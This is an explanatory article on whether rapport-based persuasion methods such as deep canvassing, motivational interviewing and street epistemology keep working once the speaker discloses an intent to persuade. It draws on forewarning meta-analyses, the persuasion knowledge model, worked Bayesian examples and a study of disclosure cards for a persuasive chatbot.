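# Do conversational persuasion techniques still work when the persuader says what they are trying to do?

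## Which conversations and which disclosures are in question?

Conversational persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does by talking with them. Some of its best-known forms are rapport-based methods, such as deep canvassing, motivational interviewing and street epistemology, which rely more on listening, questions and a good relationship between the speakers than on argument. People who use these methods do not always say at the outset that they hope to change the other person's mind. Psychologists have studied for six decades what happens when listeners know that a speaker means to persuade them, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers extended that work to conversations with AI chatbots.

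Suppose a volunteer named Dana knocks on Frank's door shortly before his city votes on opening a homeless shelter nearby. She gives her name, says she is talking with people on his street about the shelter, and asks how he feels about it on a scale from 0 to 10. He says three because of the school on the corner. Dana asks what he has seen and does not argue. She then tells him about her brother, who slept in his car for a winter after losing a job, and asks whether anyone has ever helped Frank when he really needed it. He remembers a foreman who lent him a spare room during his divorce, and they talk about that for a while. After ten minutes, Dana asks him to rate the shelter again, and he says five.

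Now suppose Dana adds one sentence to the same visit. When Frank says three, she replies, "I hope to change your mind about this," then asks the same questions and tells the same story about her brother. Frank may still finish at five, but he may also hear the story as a sales pitch and stay at three, or make an excuse to end the conversation. Dana's persuasive intent, her aim of changing Frank's view, is the same in both visits, but only the second includes an intent disclosure, a statement that tells the listener about that aim.

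### The conversations

Dana's visit follows the pattern of deep canvassing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) traces the method to David Fleischer, a political organiser who went to listen to people who had voted to ban same-sex marriage and noticed that many of them changed their opinion as they talked. Commons Library's *Deep Canvassing Scripts and Examples* collects scripts that campaigners have since written on abortion, climate change, health care and prisons. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe the usual conversation. The canvasser asks for the voter's view and for the considerations on each side, then trades personal stories with the voter and does not judge anything the voter says. Towards the end, the canvasser addresses common misconceptions, explains why she supports the policy, and asks whether the conversation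 has changed the voter's view. The conversations in their trials averaged about ten minutes.

Motivational interviewing began in the treatment of alcohol and drug problems. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, describe it as a way of talking about change that strengthens a person's own motivation. They report that it has spread to medicine, dentistry, social work, education and prisons, and has been studied in more than 2,000 controlled clinical trials. A nurse who uses it with a heavy drinker might ask what he enjoys about drinking and what bothers him, and repeat his answers back in her own words. If he mentions that he would like to sleep better, she asks him to say more. Practitioners call such remarks "change talk", and according to SMI Adviser, a clinical resource on serious mental illness, the method works by seeking out and developing them. Miller and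 Rollnick insist that a helper who sets out to persuade is no longer using the method.

Street epistemology began with the philosopher Peter Boghossian's 2013 book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*. Volunteers practised it on religious believers in parks and on campuses, and later turned to subjects such as ghosts, veganism and gun control. As Hitchens (2022) describes it in *Street Epistemology*, the questioner first builds rapport and obtains consent, then helps the other person to state a claim, say how confident they are in it, and find the reason that actually supports that confidence. If a believer in karma rates her confidence at eight out of ten, the questioner might ask, "If that reason turned out to be wrong, would you still be at eight?" The two then look for a fair test of the reason. According to Street Epistemology's own website, no scientific studies of the method exist, so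 nobody yet knows how much effect it has with or without disclosure.

The three methods have different aims, so an honest disclosure would have to be different for each. Dana wants Frank to support a particular policy. The nurse may hope the patient will drink less, but she works with reasons the patient supplies. A street epistemologist's official goal is for people to reflect on how well their reasons hold up, so a talk would count as a success even if the believer's confidence stayed at eight, as long as their reasons were better.

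### What a speaker can disclose

"Being open" about a conversation can mean several things. Each row of the table adds something that Dana could tell Frank.

| What Frank learns | How he might learn it |
|---|---|
| Identity | "I'm Dana, I'm a volunteer." |
| Sponsor | "I'm here for a group called Housing Now." |
| Topic | "I'd like to talk about the shelter." |
| Side taken | "I'm going to vote for it." |
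| Intent to persuade | "I hope to change your mind about this." |
| Technique | "I'll tell you about my brother and ask about your life, because stories move people." |
| Full instructions | Dana hands him her script and training notes. |

Listeners can often infer one item from another. Building Bridges for America, a canvassing organisation, tells its volunteers to wear a badge or a campaign shirt so that their purpose is clear at the door. The badge shows only the sponsor, but most people will guess the side and probably the intent. Dana speaks of changing Frank's mind just after he has come out against the shelter, so he can infer her side as well.

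Other forms of openness reveal less than they seem to. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's handout *Deep Canvassing* (2024) recommends that a canvasser assure people that she has not come to shame them and ask for their consent to explore their reasoning. Someone who consents has agreed to a topic and a kind of conversation, but may not realize that the canvasser hopes to change their mind.

Laws on AI systems have so far focused on identity disclosure, which tells listeners who or what is speaking but not what it aims to do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compares this kind of notice with a fuller one. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.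 One group first saw a card stating that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. Another group saw the same card with an added warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The longer card also named the policy, listed the facts, data and expert opinions that the chatbot would use, and quoted instructions that the researchers had given it. Because this card disclosed side, intent, technique and instructions together, the study cannot show which of them made the difference, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. Dana's one sentence discloses much less, so results for the long card may not apply to it.

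Their experiment also shows that disclosure can come at different moments. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds before the chat, a banner repeated the message during it, and after the survey the researchers told everyone that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. People who know the aim beforehand can listen more critically or refuse to talk, whereas those who learn it afterwards can only reconsider a view that may already have shifted. Deep canvassers come close to a late disclosure when they ask at the end whether the conversation changed anything, because the voter can probably guess from the question what the canvasser was hoping for.

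Disclosures also differ in who makes them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure appeared on the survey page, and the chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen. Participants who read the longer card also learned that the chatbot had been told not to admit its purpose, so they knew the speaker was hiding something. Frank, in the second visit, hears the aim from Dana herself, and he may think better of her for saying so. A third party's warning and a speaker's own admission could have quite different effects even if the words were the same, so an experiment on one does not establish the effect of the other.

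Keeping quiet about an aim is also different from denying it. In the first visit, Dana never mentions her hope, and Frank never asks. If he asked, "Are you trying to change my mind?" and she answered that she was only collecting opinions, she would be lying. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed the chatbot to keep quiet about its goal, but did not instruct it to give a false answer. In practice, silence and denial are harder to separate, because a speaker with such instructions has few options besides dodging or lying when asked directly. Whether silence alone can amount to manipulation is a separate, ethical question. An experiment that compares disclosure with silence cannot show how people react when they discover that a persuader has falsely denied an aim.

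### What "still works" means

Frank's move from three to five does not prove that Dana persuaded him. He may have reconsidered simply because somebody asked, or he may have wanted to be polite. To measure the conversation's effect, a researcher needs a control group of people who answer the same questions at the same times but have no conversation about the shelter. The researcher must assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. Luck matters less in larger groups, so a clear gap between them later is good evidence of an effect. In their immigration trial, Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned 7,870 survey respondents, by household, to a full deep-canvassing conversation, a shorter one without the stories, or a one-minute chat on an unrelated subject, which served as the control.

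Measuring the cost of disclosure takes three groups as well. Say that all three begin with an average support for the shelter of 50 on a 100-point scale. A week later the control group stands at 52, the people who had Dana's conversation without the stated aim stand at 60, and those who heard her state it stand at 56. The effect of each version is its distance from the control group, which makes 8 points without disclosure and 4 points with it. The share retained is the second number divided by the first:

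share retained = effect with disclosure ÷ effect without disclosure = (56 − 52) ÷ (60 − 52) = 0.5

A share of 1 would mean that disclosure did not change the effect, and a share of 0 that it eliminated the effect. A share below 0 would mean that the disclosed conversation pushed people away from the speaker's position, and a share above 1 that disclosure made the conversation more persuasive.

Saying that a method "still works" after disclosure can therefore mean either that some effect remains (a share above 0), as in Dana's conversation, or that no effect is lost, which a share of 0.5 would not satisfy. The second claim is stronger and harder to support, because a small study can miss a real loss. To show that two versions are practically equal, researchers use an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the data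 rule out a larger one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for the identity card, with a limit of 3.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Studies measure attitudes on different scales, so researchers often convert an effect into a standardised difference, written *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the shelter study were 25 points, an effect of 8 points would give *d* = 0.32. Persuasion in the field usually has smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman's full conversation moved views on immigration policy by *d* = 0.09. People who were assigned to it strongly supported 33 per cent of inclusive policies on average, against 29 per cent in the control group. When effects are this small, the share of the effect retained is hard to estimate. A simple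 comparison would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have the customary 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a *d* of 0.08 from one of 0.04.

Some studies have no control group and report only the change from before the conversation to after it. In the shelter example, those changes are 10 points without disclosure and 6 with it. Both overstate the conversation's effect by 2 points, because the control group rose by that much without a conversation. The share of the effect retained with disclosure therefore comes out as 0.6 (6/10) instead of the correct 0.5 (4/8).

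The overstatement can be much bigger. *Screening and Brief Interventions for Hazardous and Harmful Alcohol Use* reports a South African trial of brief counselling for students who drank too much. The counselled students' average score on a drinking questionnaire fell by 4.5 points within a year, from 18.0 to 13.5, but the control group's average also fell by 3 points, from 14.0 to 11.0. That leaves an improvement of 1.5 points for the counselling, and even this may be slightly too high, since the counselled students started with the higher score and had further to fall.

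People in control groups change for several reasons. Studies of heavy drinkers often recruit people during an unusually bad spell, and *Brief Intervention in Primary Care Settings* explains that such people tend to drift back towards their own average (regression to the mean). Answering questions can also have an effect. *Can Simply Answering Research Questions Change Behaviour?* (McCambridge and Kypri, 2011) pooled trials in which some participants answered more questions about their drinking than others, and found that the extra questions lowered later scores on the same kind of questionnaire by about 1 point. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find (Jecks, Field and colleagues, 2018, in *Proceedings of the 15th annual conference of INEBRIA*). An intent disclosure could interfere with that guess, since it tells people what the speaker wants just before somebody asks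 for their opinion again.

These problems affect Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no card, 13.1 with the identity card and 6.3 with the longer card, but everyone in the study talked to the chatbot. The differences between groups are sound because participants were randomly assigned, so any general drift cancels out. The claim that disclosure halved persuasion is less certain because it depends on how much support would have changed without a conversation. If support would have risen by 2 points anyway, about 40% of the persuasive effect would have remained with the longer card. The drift may well be small, since the researchers did not select participants for extreme views and the average starting position was close to 50.

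Disclosure can also reduce an effect by ending the conversation. Suppose Dana's sentence makes half of the people she meets close the door, while the rest respond to her stories as they would have without it. The share retained is 1 among those who stay but 0.5 among everyone she approached, and the second figure is the one that matters to her campaign. Kalla and Broockman's main estimates include everyone who identified themselves at the door, whether or not they kept talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of chat before participants could continue the survey, so their figures leave out people who, in an ordinary encounter, would have read the card and walked away.

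## Why would knowing a speaker's aim change how people respond?

When Dana tells Frank, "I hope to change your mind about this," she gives him no information about homeless shelters. If her statement affects how much he changes his mind, it does so by changing how he interprets everything else she says. The best-known account of how that happens comes from marketing research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to deal with them.

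### The persuasion knowledge model

In the model, a listener draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is what Frank knows about shelters, homelessness and his own street. Agent knowledge is what he knows about the speaker, such as that Dana is a volunteer and seems earnest. Persuasion knowledge covers what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how those tactics affect people, how well they work and whether they are fair. Frank doesn't need training in psychology to have it. He has learned it from dealing with car salesmen, watching political adverts and talking his own friends into things.

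When people lack one kind of knowledge, they rely more on the others. If Frank had once managed a shelter, he could judge Dana's claims directly. Someone who knows nothing about shelters has to judge them by who she is and what she seems to be trying to do.

For disclosure, the most important step is what Friestad and Wright call the "change of meaning". While Frank thinks Dana is asking who has helped him out of friendly interest, he simply answers. Once he recognises the question as a tactic that canvassers use to make people sympathetic, it means something else to him. He may start watching Dana instead of thinking about the foreman, or feel that she sees him as the sort of person such questions work on. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024) gives an example from restaurant reviews. A diner who finds no hygiene grade on a restaurant's Yelp page may assume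 there was a glitch, but a diner who has thought about why someone might leave a grade out will take it as a bad sign.

Friestad and Wright call the listener's response "coping", which they do not equate with resistance. Listeners have goals of their own and use persuasion knowledge to reach them. Frank may want to vote sensibly, be kind to a volunteer, avoid looking like a pushover or get back to his dinner. If he mainly wants to vote sensibly, Dana's admission could help him, because he now knows he is hearing one side's case and can ask her what the other side would say. He might still agree with her. If he mainly wants his dinner, the same admission gives him a reason to close the door. The model therefore does not predict whether admitting an aim will make persuasion more or less effective, so it is useful as a description but hard to refute as a theory. Isaac and Calder (2025) argue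 in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the field has been better at demonstrating effects than at building the theory to explain them.

### When listeners suspect a motive

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that shoppers apply persuasion knowledge to a salesperson only after inferring that the salesperson's behaviour may be meant to persuade them. Shoppers are more likely to infer this when the motive comes easily to mind and they have attention to spare. The researchers compared people who were busy dealing with the salesperson with people who only watched. Both groups took an ulterior motive into account when it was easy to think of, but when it was less obvious, the busy participants tended to miss it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

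Frank is like the busy participants. He has to answer Dana's questions, follow her story and search his own memory, so a neighbour listening from the next porch would probably see sooner where the talk was heading. If Campbell and Kirmani's results carry over to doorsteps, disclosing intent should make the most difference when a conversation is absorbing and its aim isn't obvious, as is largely true of rapport-based methods. It should make little difference to someone who has already noticed the campaign shirt.

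Persuaders usually do worse once listeners notice their motive. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021) pooled the marketing research and found that most studies reported less favourable evaluations when people used their knowledge of persuasion, although the findings varied considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues) combined 61 papers on labels telling readers that a company had paid for an article or post. It found that these labels, which disclose a sponsor but do not state an aim, lowered both credibility and attitudes to the brand.

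People can also carry suspicion from one persuader to the next. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen et al., 2015) describes people who generalise from a bad experience to a stereotype such as "all advertising is untruthful". Someone like that would hold Dana's admission against her whatever she said next.

### When recognising a tactic helps the speaker

Some tactics look better once people think about them. Isaac and Grayson (2017) argued in *Beyond Skepticism* that persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about when to trust a persuader as well as when to be wary. According to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), the two researchers first asked more than 400 consumers to judge 20 advertising and sales tactics. The consumers judged promises to match a competitor's price or refund an unhappy customer as trustworthy, while "limited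 time" offers came near the bottom.

The researchers then asked some participants to consider why a company might have chosen its advertising approach, and others to think about what they look for in headphones, before showing them all an advert for headphones. When the advert quoted good reviews from industry experts, the participants who had thought about the tactic liked the advert more than the others did. When it used testimonials from paid actors, thinking about the tactic didn't make participants like the advert more.

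Isaac and Grayson suspected that earlier experiments had found so much scepticism partly because they prompted it. A typical experiment reminded participants that marketers try to manipulate them, then found that they distrusted marketers. In a later test with more than 2,500 participants, *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) compared such prompts with balanced ones that mentioned good and bad motives, and found that the two could affect scepticism differently. The wording of a disclosure may matter for the same reason. The warning in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", sounds more sinister than "I hope to change your mind", though both disclose an intent to persuade.

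Training can help people tell fair tactics from unfair ones. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught people to check whether an authority figure in an advert had real expertise on the product or only looked like an expert. Trained participants then found adverts with illegitimate authorities less persuasive, and adverts with legitimate ones more persuasive, than untrained participants did. In a further experiment, the resistance lasted beyond the session and extended to adverts the training had not covered. People resisted deceptive adverts most after the researchers had convinced them that they could be fooled too.

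General suspicion would have made both kinds of advert less persuasive, so these participants must have become better at telling them apart. But they had a rule for doing so, whereas Dana only alerts Frank that he ought to be judging, and he may not know what would make her methods fair or unfair. Also, nobody in the headphone experiment heard an advertiser announce an aim. *Sales and sincerity* (2008) comes closer to Dana's case. It examined people who recommend a product to an acquaintance to earn a reward. Admitting the reward improved the listener's opinion of the recommender, but only when the listener could give the exchange full attention.

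### Reactance and biased counterarguing

Disclosing the speaker's aim could make a conversation less persuasive for at least three reasons. The listener may dislike being pushed, may set out to defend an existing view, or may correctly conclude that the speaker's evidence is weaker than it looked. A single experiment often can't show which reason applies, because each can reduce average persuasion by the same amount.

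In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people are motivated to reassert their freedom when it seems threatened, a motive he called reactance. On this account, Frank believes he is free to oppose the shelter, takes Dana's sentence as an attempt to remove that freedom, and restores it by staying at three. He does not need to find anything wrong with her story, or even to know what she is going to say. Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, a 2003 review of forewarning experiments, point out that this resistance should be strongest when the warning states an intent to persuade, since naming a topic is less threatening. They cite a 1986 experiment by Fukada in which participants warned of such an intent worried more about someone manipulating their opinions than participants who weren't. That supports the idea that people feel threatened, but it does not show that they reject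 the message as a result.

If reactance is the main cause, knowing the speaker's aim should weaken good arguments about as much as bad ones, and pushier wording should reduce persuasion further. Reactance can also explain a share retained below 0. Someone who only discounted Dana's story would stay at three, but someone who wants to prove that she can't push him around may drop to two.

Biased counterarguing takes more effort. Once Frank knows that Dana wants to change his mind, he begins to collect objections, such as the school, the traffic and a news report about a shelter across town, and he listens for flaws when she speaks. Wood and Quinn describe several experiments in which people expecting a message against their views on an issue that mattered to them came up with thoughts opposing the message and supporting their own side. This kind of critical thinking is biased when it is applied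 unevenly. Frank would be reasoning well if he examined the news report as closely as Dana's claims, but people defending a position tend to examine evidence less closely when it supports them.

Because counterarguing requires thought, disclosing the aim should reduce persuasion less when listeners are distracted and more when they have time to prepare. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) suggests that producing good counterarguments may also take a fair amount of knowledge about the issue. Timing matters too, as Wood and Quinn explain. A bare "I am going to try to persuade you" gives a listener nothing to argue against until the topic becomes clear, so any effect through counterarguing should appear only once the message arrives, although reactance could begin at once.

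PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* summarises experiments showing that a listener's existing view can affect how much a suspected motive reduces trust. Participants judged a salesperson's pitch for a Lenovo laptop, and were more likely to suspect ulterior motives when the salesperson said nothing negative about it. Among participants who suspected such motives, those who already liked Lenovo laptops trusted the pitch more than those who did not. The researchers concluded that people ignore what they know about persuaders when the message suits them. Some of the difference could be reasonable, though, since good experiences with a brand are independent grounds for believing praise of it.

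### Correct discounting

Frank may also change his mind less because he has learned that Dana wants to persuade him, which gives her a reason to mention only the evidence that supports the shelter. He should therefore give her evidence less weight, and he can use probability theory to work out how much less.

Suppose Frank thinks there is a 50% chance that shelters like this one leave crime in the surrounding streets unchanged. Studies of the question are imperfect. Each has a 70% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false.

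In the first case, a neutral librarian picks one study at random and tells Frank that it favours the claim. Frank updates his belief by multiplying the odds he began with by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing this news if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

likelihood ratio = 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75

His odds were 1 to 1 and are now 1.75 to 1, which is a probability of 1.75 ÷ 2.75, or about 64%.

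Now suppose Dana brings the study. She has read all five independent studies that exist, and she shows Frank a favourable one if there is one. He holds the same document as before, but he learns from it only that at least one of the five studies was favourable, which was almost certain whether or not the claim is true. The chance of at least one favourable study is one minus the chance that all five are unfavourable. That is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 0.998, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.922, if it is false.

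likelihood ratio = 0.998 ÷ 0.922 = 1.08

Frank's belief should rise only to about 52%. The more studies Dana has to choose from, the less her choice tells him.

| Studies to choose from | Chance of a favourable one if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Frank's belief on seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.640 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 52% |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.994 | 50% |

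But if Dana brought no studies, Frank could infer that all five were unfavourable. That result is about 32 times as likely if the claim is false than if it is true, so his belief in the claim should fall to about 3%.

Knowing that a speaker selected the evidence can therefore make it much less persuasive, even to a rational listener. If Frank first took Dana for a neutral surveyor, he would have treated her study like the librarian's and risen by 14 points. Once he knows that she picked it, he should rise by only 2, so about 0.14 of the effect remains. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, roughly half of the chatbot's effect remained after the longer warning. This smaller loss could in principle consist entirely of correct discounting, though we can't tell from the experiment whether it did.

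How far a listener's belief should fall after a disclosure depends on what the listener assumed beforehand. If Frank had already thought Dana was equally likely to be picking her study or reporting one at random, his belief would have risen to 56%, and learning that she had picked it should lower his belief by only 4 points. The justified drop also depends on what the disclosure implies. Someone can hope to change another person's mind and still report the evidence fairly, so "I hope to change your mind" does not by itself justify the full drop to 52%.

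Dana can prevent the discount by showing Frank all five studies instead of choosing which ones he sees. Suppose four of them favour the claim. The likelihood ratio is 1.75 for each favourable study and 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5, for the unfavourable one.

likelihood ratio = 1.75⁴ × 0.5 = 4.7

Frank's belief should rise to about 82%, whatever Dana hopes he will conclude.

Some evidence is hard to cherry-pick. Suppose Frank also wants to know whether the shelter will have staff on duty all night, and again starts by putting the chance at 50%. The chance that the council has published a signed contract for night staff is 0.9 if the shelter will have them and 0.02 if it won't, since councils occasionally sign contracts and then drop them. Dana finds the contract and shows it to him.

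likelihood ratio = 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45

Frank's belief in Dana's claim should rise to about 98%. Dana looked for the contract because it would help her case, but a librarian who looked for it would have found the same document on the council's website. Whoever reports it, the contract is 45 times as likely to turn up if her claim is true as if it is false. If the claim were false, Dana could probably still show Frank a favourable study, but she would have only a one in fifty chance of being able to show him a contract. Even if she could have looked for five different documents this strong, the chance of finding at least one would be under 10% if her claim were false, so finding one should still raise Frank's belief to about 91%.

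The calculation assumes that the contract is genuine. If there were a one in ten chance that Dana would forge a convincing contract when none existed, the ratio would fall from 45 to less than 8. Frank can remove most of that doubt by looking at the council's website himself.

### Telling the reasons apart

Researchers can separate the three reasons by varying the conversation and testing whether disclosure then reduces persuasion by less. For each reason, the table gives the result to expect if it were the only one at work.

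| Change to the disclosed visit | If the loss is reactance | If it is biased counterarguing | If it is correct discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana adds, "It's entirely your decision" | Loss shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Noisy roadworks distract Frank | Little change | Loss shrinks | Loss may shrink, as he forgets to ask how she chose her evidence |
| Frank already leans towards the shelter | Some loss remains | Loss mostly disappears | Loss remains |
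| Dana shows every study instead of one | Little change | Little change | Loss disappears |

In practice, these reasons will mix. A listener who feels pushed may also look for objections, including the valid one that Dana chose her evidence. Outside an invented example, it is hard to say how much a listener should discount the evidence, because nobody knows how many studies or stories a real canvasser had to choose from.

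Flattery offers a cleaner comparison because the speaker has less to gain from it once the customer has bought something. Main, in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, asked people to judge a salesperson who compliments a customer either before or after a purchase. A compliment before the purchase may well be part of the pitch, and participants adjusted for that accurately. After the purchase, when the salesperson has much less to gain, participants were still suspicious and judged the salesperson more harshly than the situation warranted.

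### Which persuasion ought to survive disclosure

When a persuader tells a fair-minded listener their aim, they should lose only the part of the effect that depended on the listener mistaking that aim. Checkable facts that would be unlikely if the claim were false should keep their effect, as should a complete account of the evidence and arguments the listener can test without trusting the speaker. If Dana points out that Frank supported a clinic for addicts on the same corner last year, Frank can decide for himself whether the two cases differ.

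Personal stories can keep some of their force when the listener knows the speaker's aim. Frank learns almost nothing from the story of Dana's brother about how people usually become homeless, since a campaign can find a sympathetic case whether or not such cases are typical. But one true story is enough to show that a man with a job can end up sleeping in his car within a year. If Frank had thought that impossible, he has learned something, whatever Dana's motive. The story may also help him imagine a winter in a car, which he could have known about in the abstract without giving it any weight.

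The memory of the foreman is stronger in one respect, because Frank supplied it himself and knows it is true. But Dana chose to ask who had helped him, not who had taken advantage of his help, so a careful listener would answer both questions. If the spare room still seems important to him after that, her aim is no reason to dismiss it.

Her warmth is harder to classify. Frank has no reason to stop listening if he listened because she was patient and interested, and she really was. But if he relaxed because he thought she had no stake in his answer, the disclosure removes that reason. Insincere compliments, invented deadlines and white coats worn to fake expertise should fail altogether, because they work only as long as people believe they are real.

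Real listeners depart from this standard in both directions. Frank might refuse even to look at the council's contract out of reactance. Some tactics that ought to fail still partly work after people have seen through them. In research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, summarised by their university, HKUST (2010), customers recognised a salesperson's flattery as insincere and corrected for it in their considered judgement, but they kept an underlying favourable impression of the flatterer.

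## What did experiments on forewarning find?

Psychologists began testing versions of Dana's extra sentence in the early 1960s. They call the technique forewarning, which means telling people in advance that a message is coming, which side it takes, or that the speaker hopes to persuade them. In one of the first experiments, published in 1961, Allyn and Festinger expected a warning to cause "hesitancy, suspicion, and perhaps some hostility", and the participants they warned did change their minds less than those they didn't. Later experiments had mixed results, and by 1969 the psychologist William McGuire called the effect "frustratingly elusive".

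Wood and Quinn found in their review that much of the disagreement was due to when researchers asked for people's opinions. On average, the results when they asked right after the warning were the opposite of those when they waited until the message was over.

### A typical experiment

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1979 experiment is typical of this research. They gave 116 students a message in favour of a change in university policy that students were likely to oppose. Researchers in this field often used proposals such as compulsory comprehensive exams for final-year students. Some students learned that the change would come soon enough to affect them, and others that it was years away. About half first read a warning that the message was an attempt to persuade them. Afterwards, all the students gave their opinion of the proposal.

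Wood and Quinn reported the result as a standardised difference, *d*, which is negative when warned people agreed less than unwarned people. Among the 41 students who expected the change soon, *d* was −1.32, which implies that the average warned student agreed less than about nine out of ten unwarned students. Among the 75 students for whom the change was years away, *d* was −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Frank would belong with the first group, since the shelter would open near his home.

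### Agreeing before the argument starts

In 20 experiments, researchers warned people about a persuasive message and asked for their opinion before it arrived. Wood and Quinn averaged the results in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to the more precise studies. They found that the warned people had already moved towards the speaker's side by *d* = 0.37.

McGuire and a colleague, Millman, had suggested in 1965 that this happens because giving in to an argument can make people feel gullible. Someone who expects to be persuaded may agree in advance and then feel that nobody persuaded them. If Frank heard that a speaker who wins over every audience was coming to talk about the shelter, he might decide that he had never been much against it.

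The pooled results fit this self-image account. People changed their opinions a good deal when they expected an expert (0.71) and hardly at all when they expected a peer (−0.04). They changed most (0.88) when researchers told them that earlier audiences had found the message convincing. In seven experiments, researchers told some participants that they would not hear the message after all, and the difference between warned and unwarned people almost disappeared (0.08). On this account, people could keep their old opinion because, with no speech to give in to, they had no need to save face.

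The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had a different explanation. They thought people were moving to the middle of the scale to look reasonable. Since everyone in these experiments initially opposed the speaker's position, moving towards the middle also meant moving towards the speaker. But people can move to the middle without knowing which side the speaker is on, so on this explanation a warning that named only the topic should also have moved them. Those warnings had little effect (0.11, in three experiments). People also moved no further when they expected to state their views in public.

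Cialdini's explanation may still apply to doorstep conversations. In two experiments, some participants expected an immediate discussion with someone who disagreed with them, on a subject that mattered little to them. Their opinions moved by 0.87, compared with 0.29 for participants who expected to give their opinion in private. Frank might soften his answer in the same way just because he is about to talk with Dana and would rather not seem stubborn.

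People who are warned may start to agree before they hear any arguments, which can mislead researchers who study disclosure. Warnings that stated an intent to persuade as well as the topic and side produced more of this early agreement (0.42) than warnings that gave only the topic and side (0.22). If Dana announced her aim and then asked for Frank's first rating, he might say four instead of three. If he said five at the end, she would record a gain of one point instead of two. Researchers should therefore take the first rating before the disclosure or use a control group.

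When a topic mattered to them, people who had been warned moved away from the speaker's position before the speaker had said anything (−0.31). This result comes from three experiments that compared topics that mattered to the participants with topics that didn't.

### After the message

Wood and Quinn's second meta-analysis covered 17 experiments that measured opinions after the message. Warned people agreed with the message less than unwarned people did (*d* = −0.38), and the difference was in this direction in nearly all of the experiments. An earlier meta-analysis by William Benoit (1998) pooled 12 studies and found a correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance, which corresponds to a *d* of about −0.37.

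McGuire and Millman compared the opinions of warned and unwarned people before and after they read messages on general subjects, such as the difficulty of finding a cure for cancer. Before the message, warned people were 0.24 closer to the speaker's side than unwarned people, but after it the two groups agreed with the speaker equally.

The next table shows how the loss varied with the subject and with the content of the warning.

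| Experiments | Number | Warned compared with unwarned (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.38 |
| Subject matters a lot to the listener | 6 | −0.92 |
| Subject matters little (same experiments) | 6 | −0.01 |
| Warning states only the intent to persuade | 5 | −0.45 |
| Warning gives the topic and side | 7 | −0.42 |
| Warning gives intent, topic and side | 3 | −0.39 |

The results behind both averages vary widely, so the contrast between −0.92 and −0.01 may not settle when a warning matters. On the topics that mattered, the six results ranged from −0.17 to −2.70. Chen and colleagues reported the two most extreme in 1992, from only 60 people in total. A rough recalculation without those two gives an average of about −0.6, which is still a large loss.

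On subjects that mattered little to participants, one experiment found that warned people agreed much more than unwarned people (an effect size of 1.13), and another found that they agreed less (−0.62). Across seven further experiments on such subjects, which did not vary how much was at stake, Wood and Quinn found that warnings reduced agreement by an average of 0.23. People probably resist more when they have something at stake, but a warning can still reduce persuasion when they don't.

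### Time to prepare

Researchers have also tested whether warned people resist less when they are kept from thinking of objections. In three experiments, they gave some participants an unrelated task between the warning and the message. These participants agreed with the message about as much as people who had not been warned. The same pattern appeared within single experiments. In one by Romero and colleagues, warned participants who had no such task agreed less than unwarned ones by 0.69, while those who did the task agreed no less than unwarned ones.

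A listener who was correctly discounting the speaker's evidence would have no reason to stop after a few minutes of puzzles, unless the puzzles made him forget the warning. So these experiments suggest that much of the loss in persuasion came from objections people had prepared in advance. However, there are only three such experiments, and Chen and colleagues ran two of them.

Three experiments on topics that mattered to participants compared a message that came immediately after the warning with one that came up to ten minutes later. Wood and Quinn found that the delay increased resistance by 0.34.

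Dana's sentence gives Frank little time to prepare, because she immediately asks what he has seen on his street. He would have much longer if her group had posted a leaflet the day before saying that a volunteer would come round to change his mind. The experiments in the review didn't test the effect of a full day's warning, since Wood and Quinn included only messages that participants expected within 15 minutes.

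### Does the warning have to mention persuasion?

People resisted about equally whether the warning stated an intent to persuade, gave the topic and side, or did both. Wood and Quinn take this as evidence against reactance as the explanation, because reactance should be strongest when a warning states the aim outright. They also note that such warnings had made people more inclined to agree before the message.

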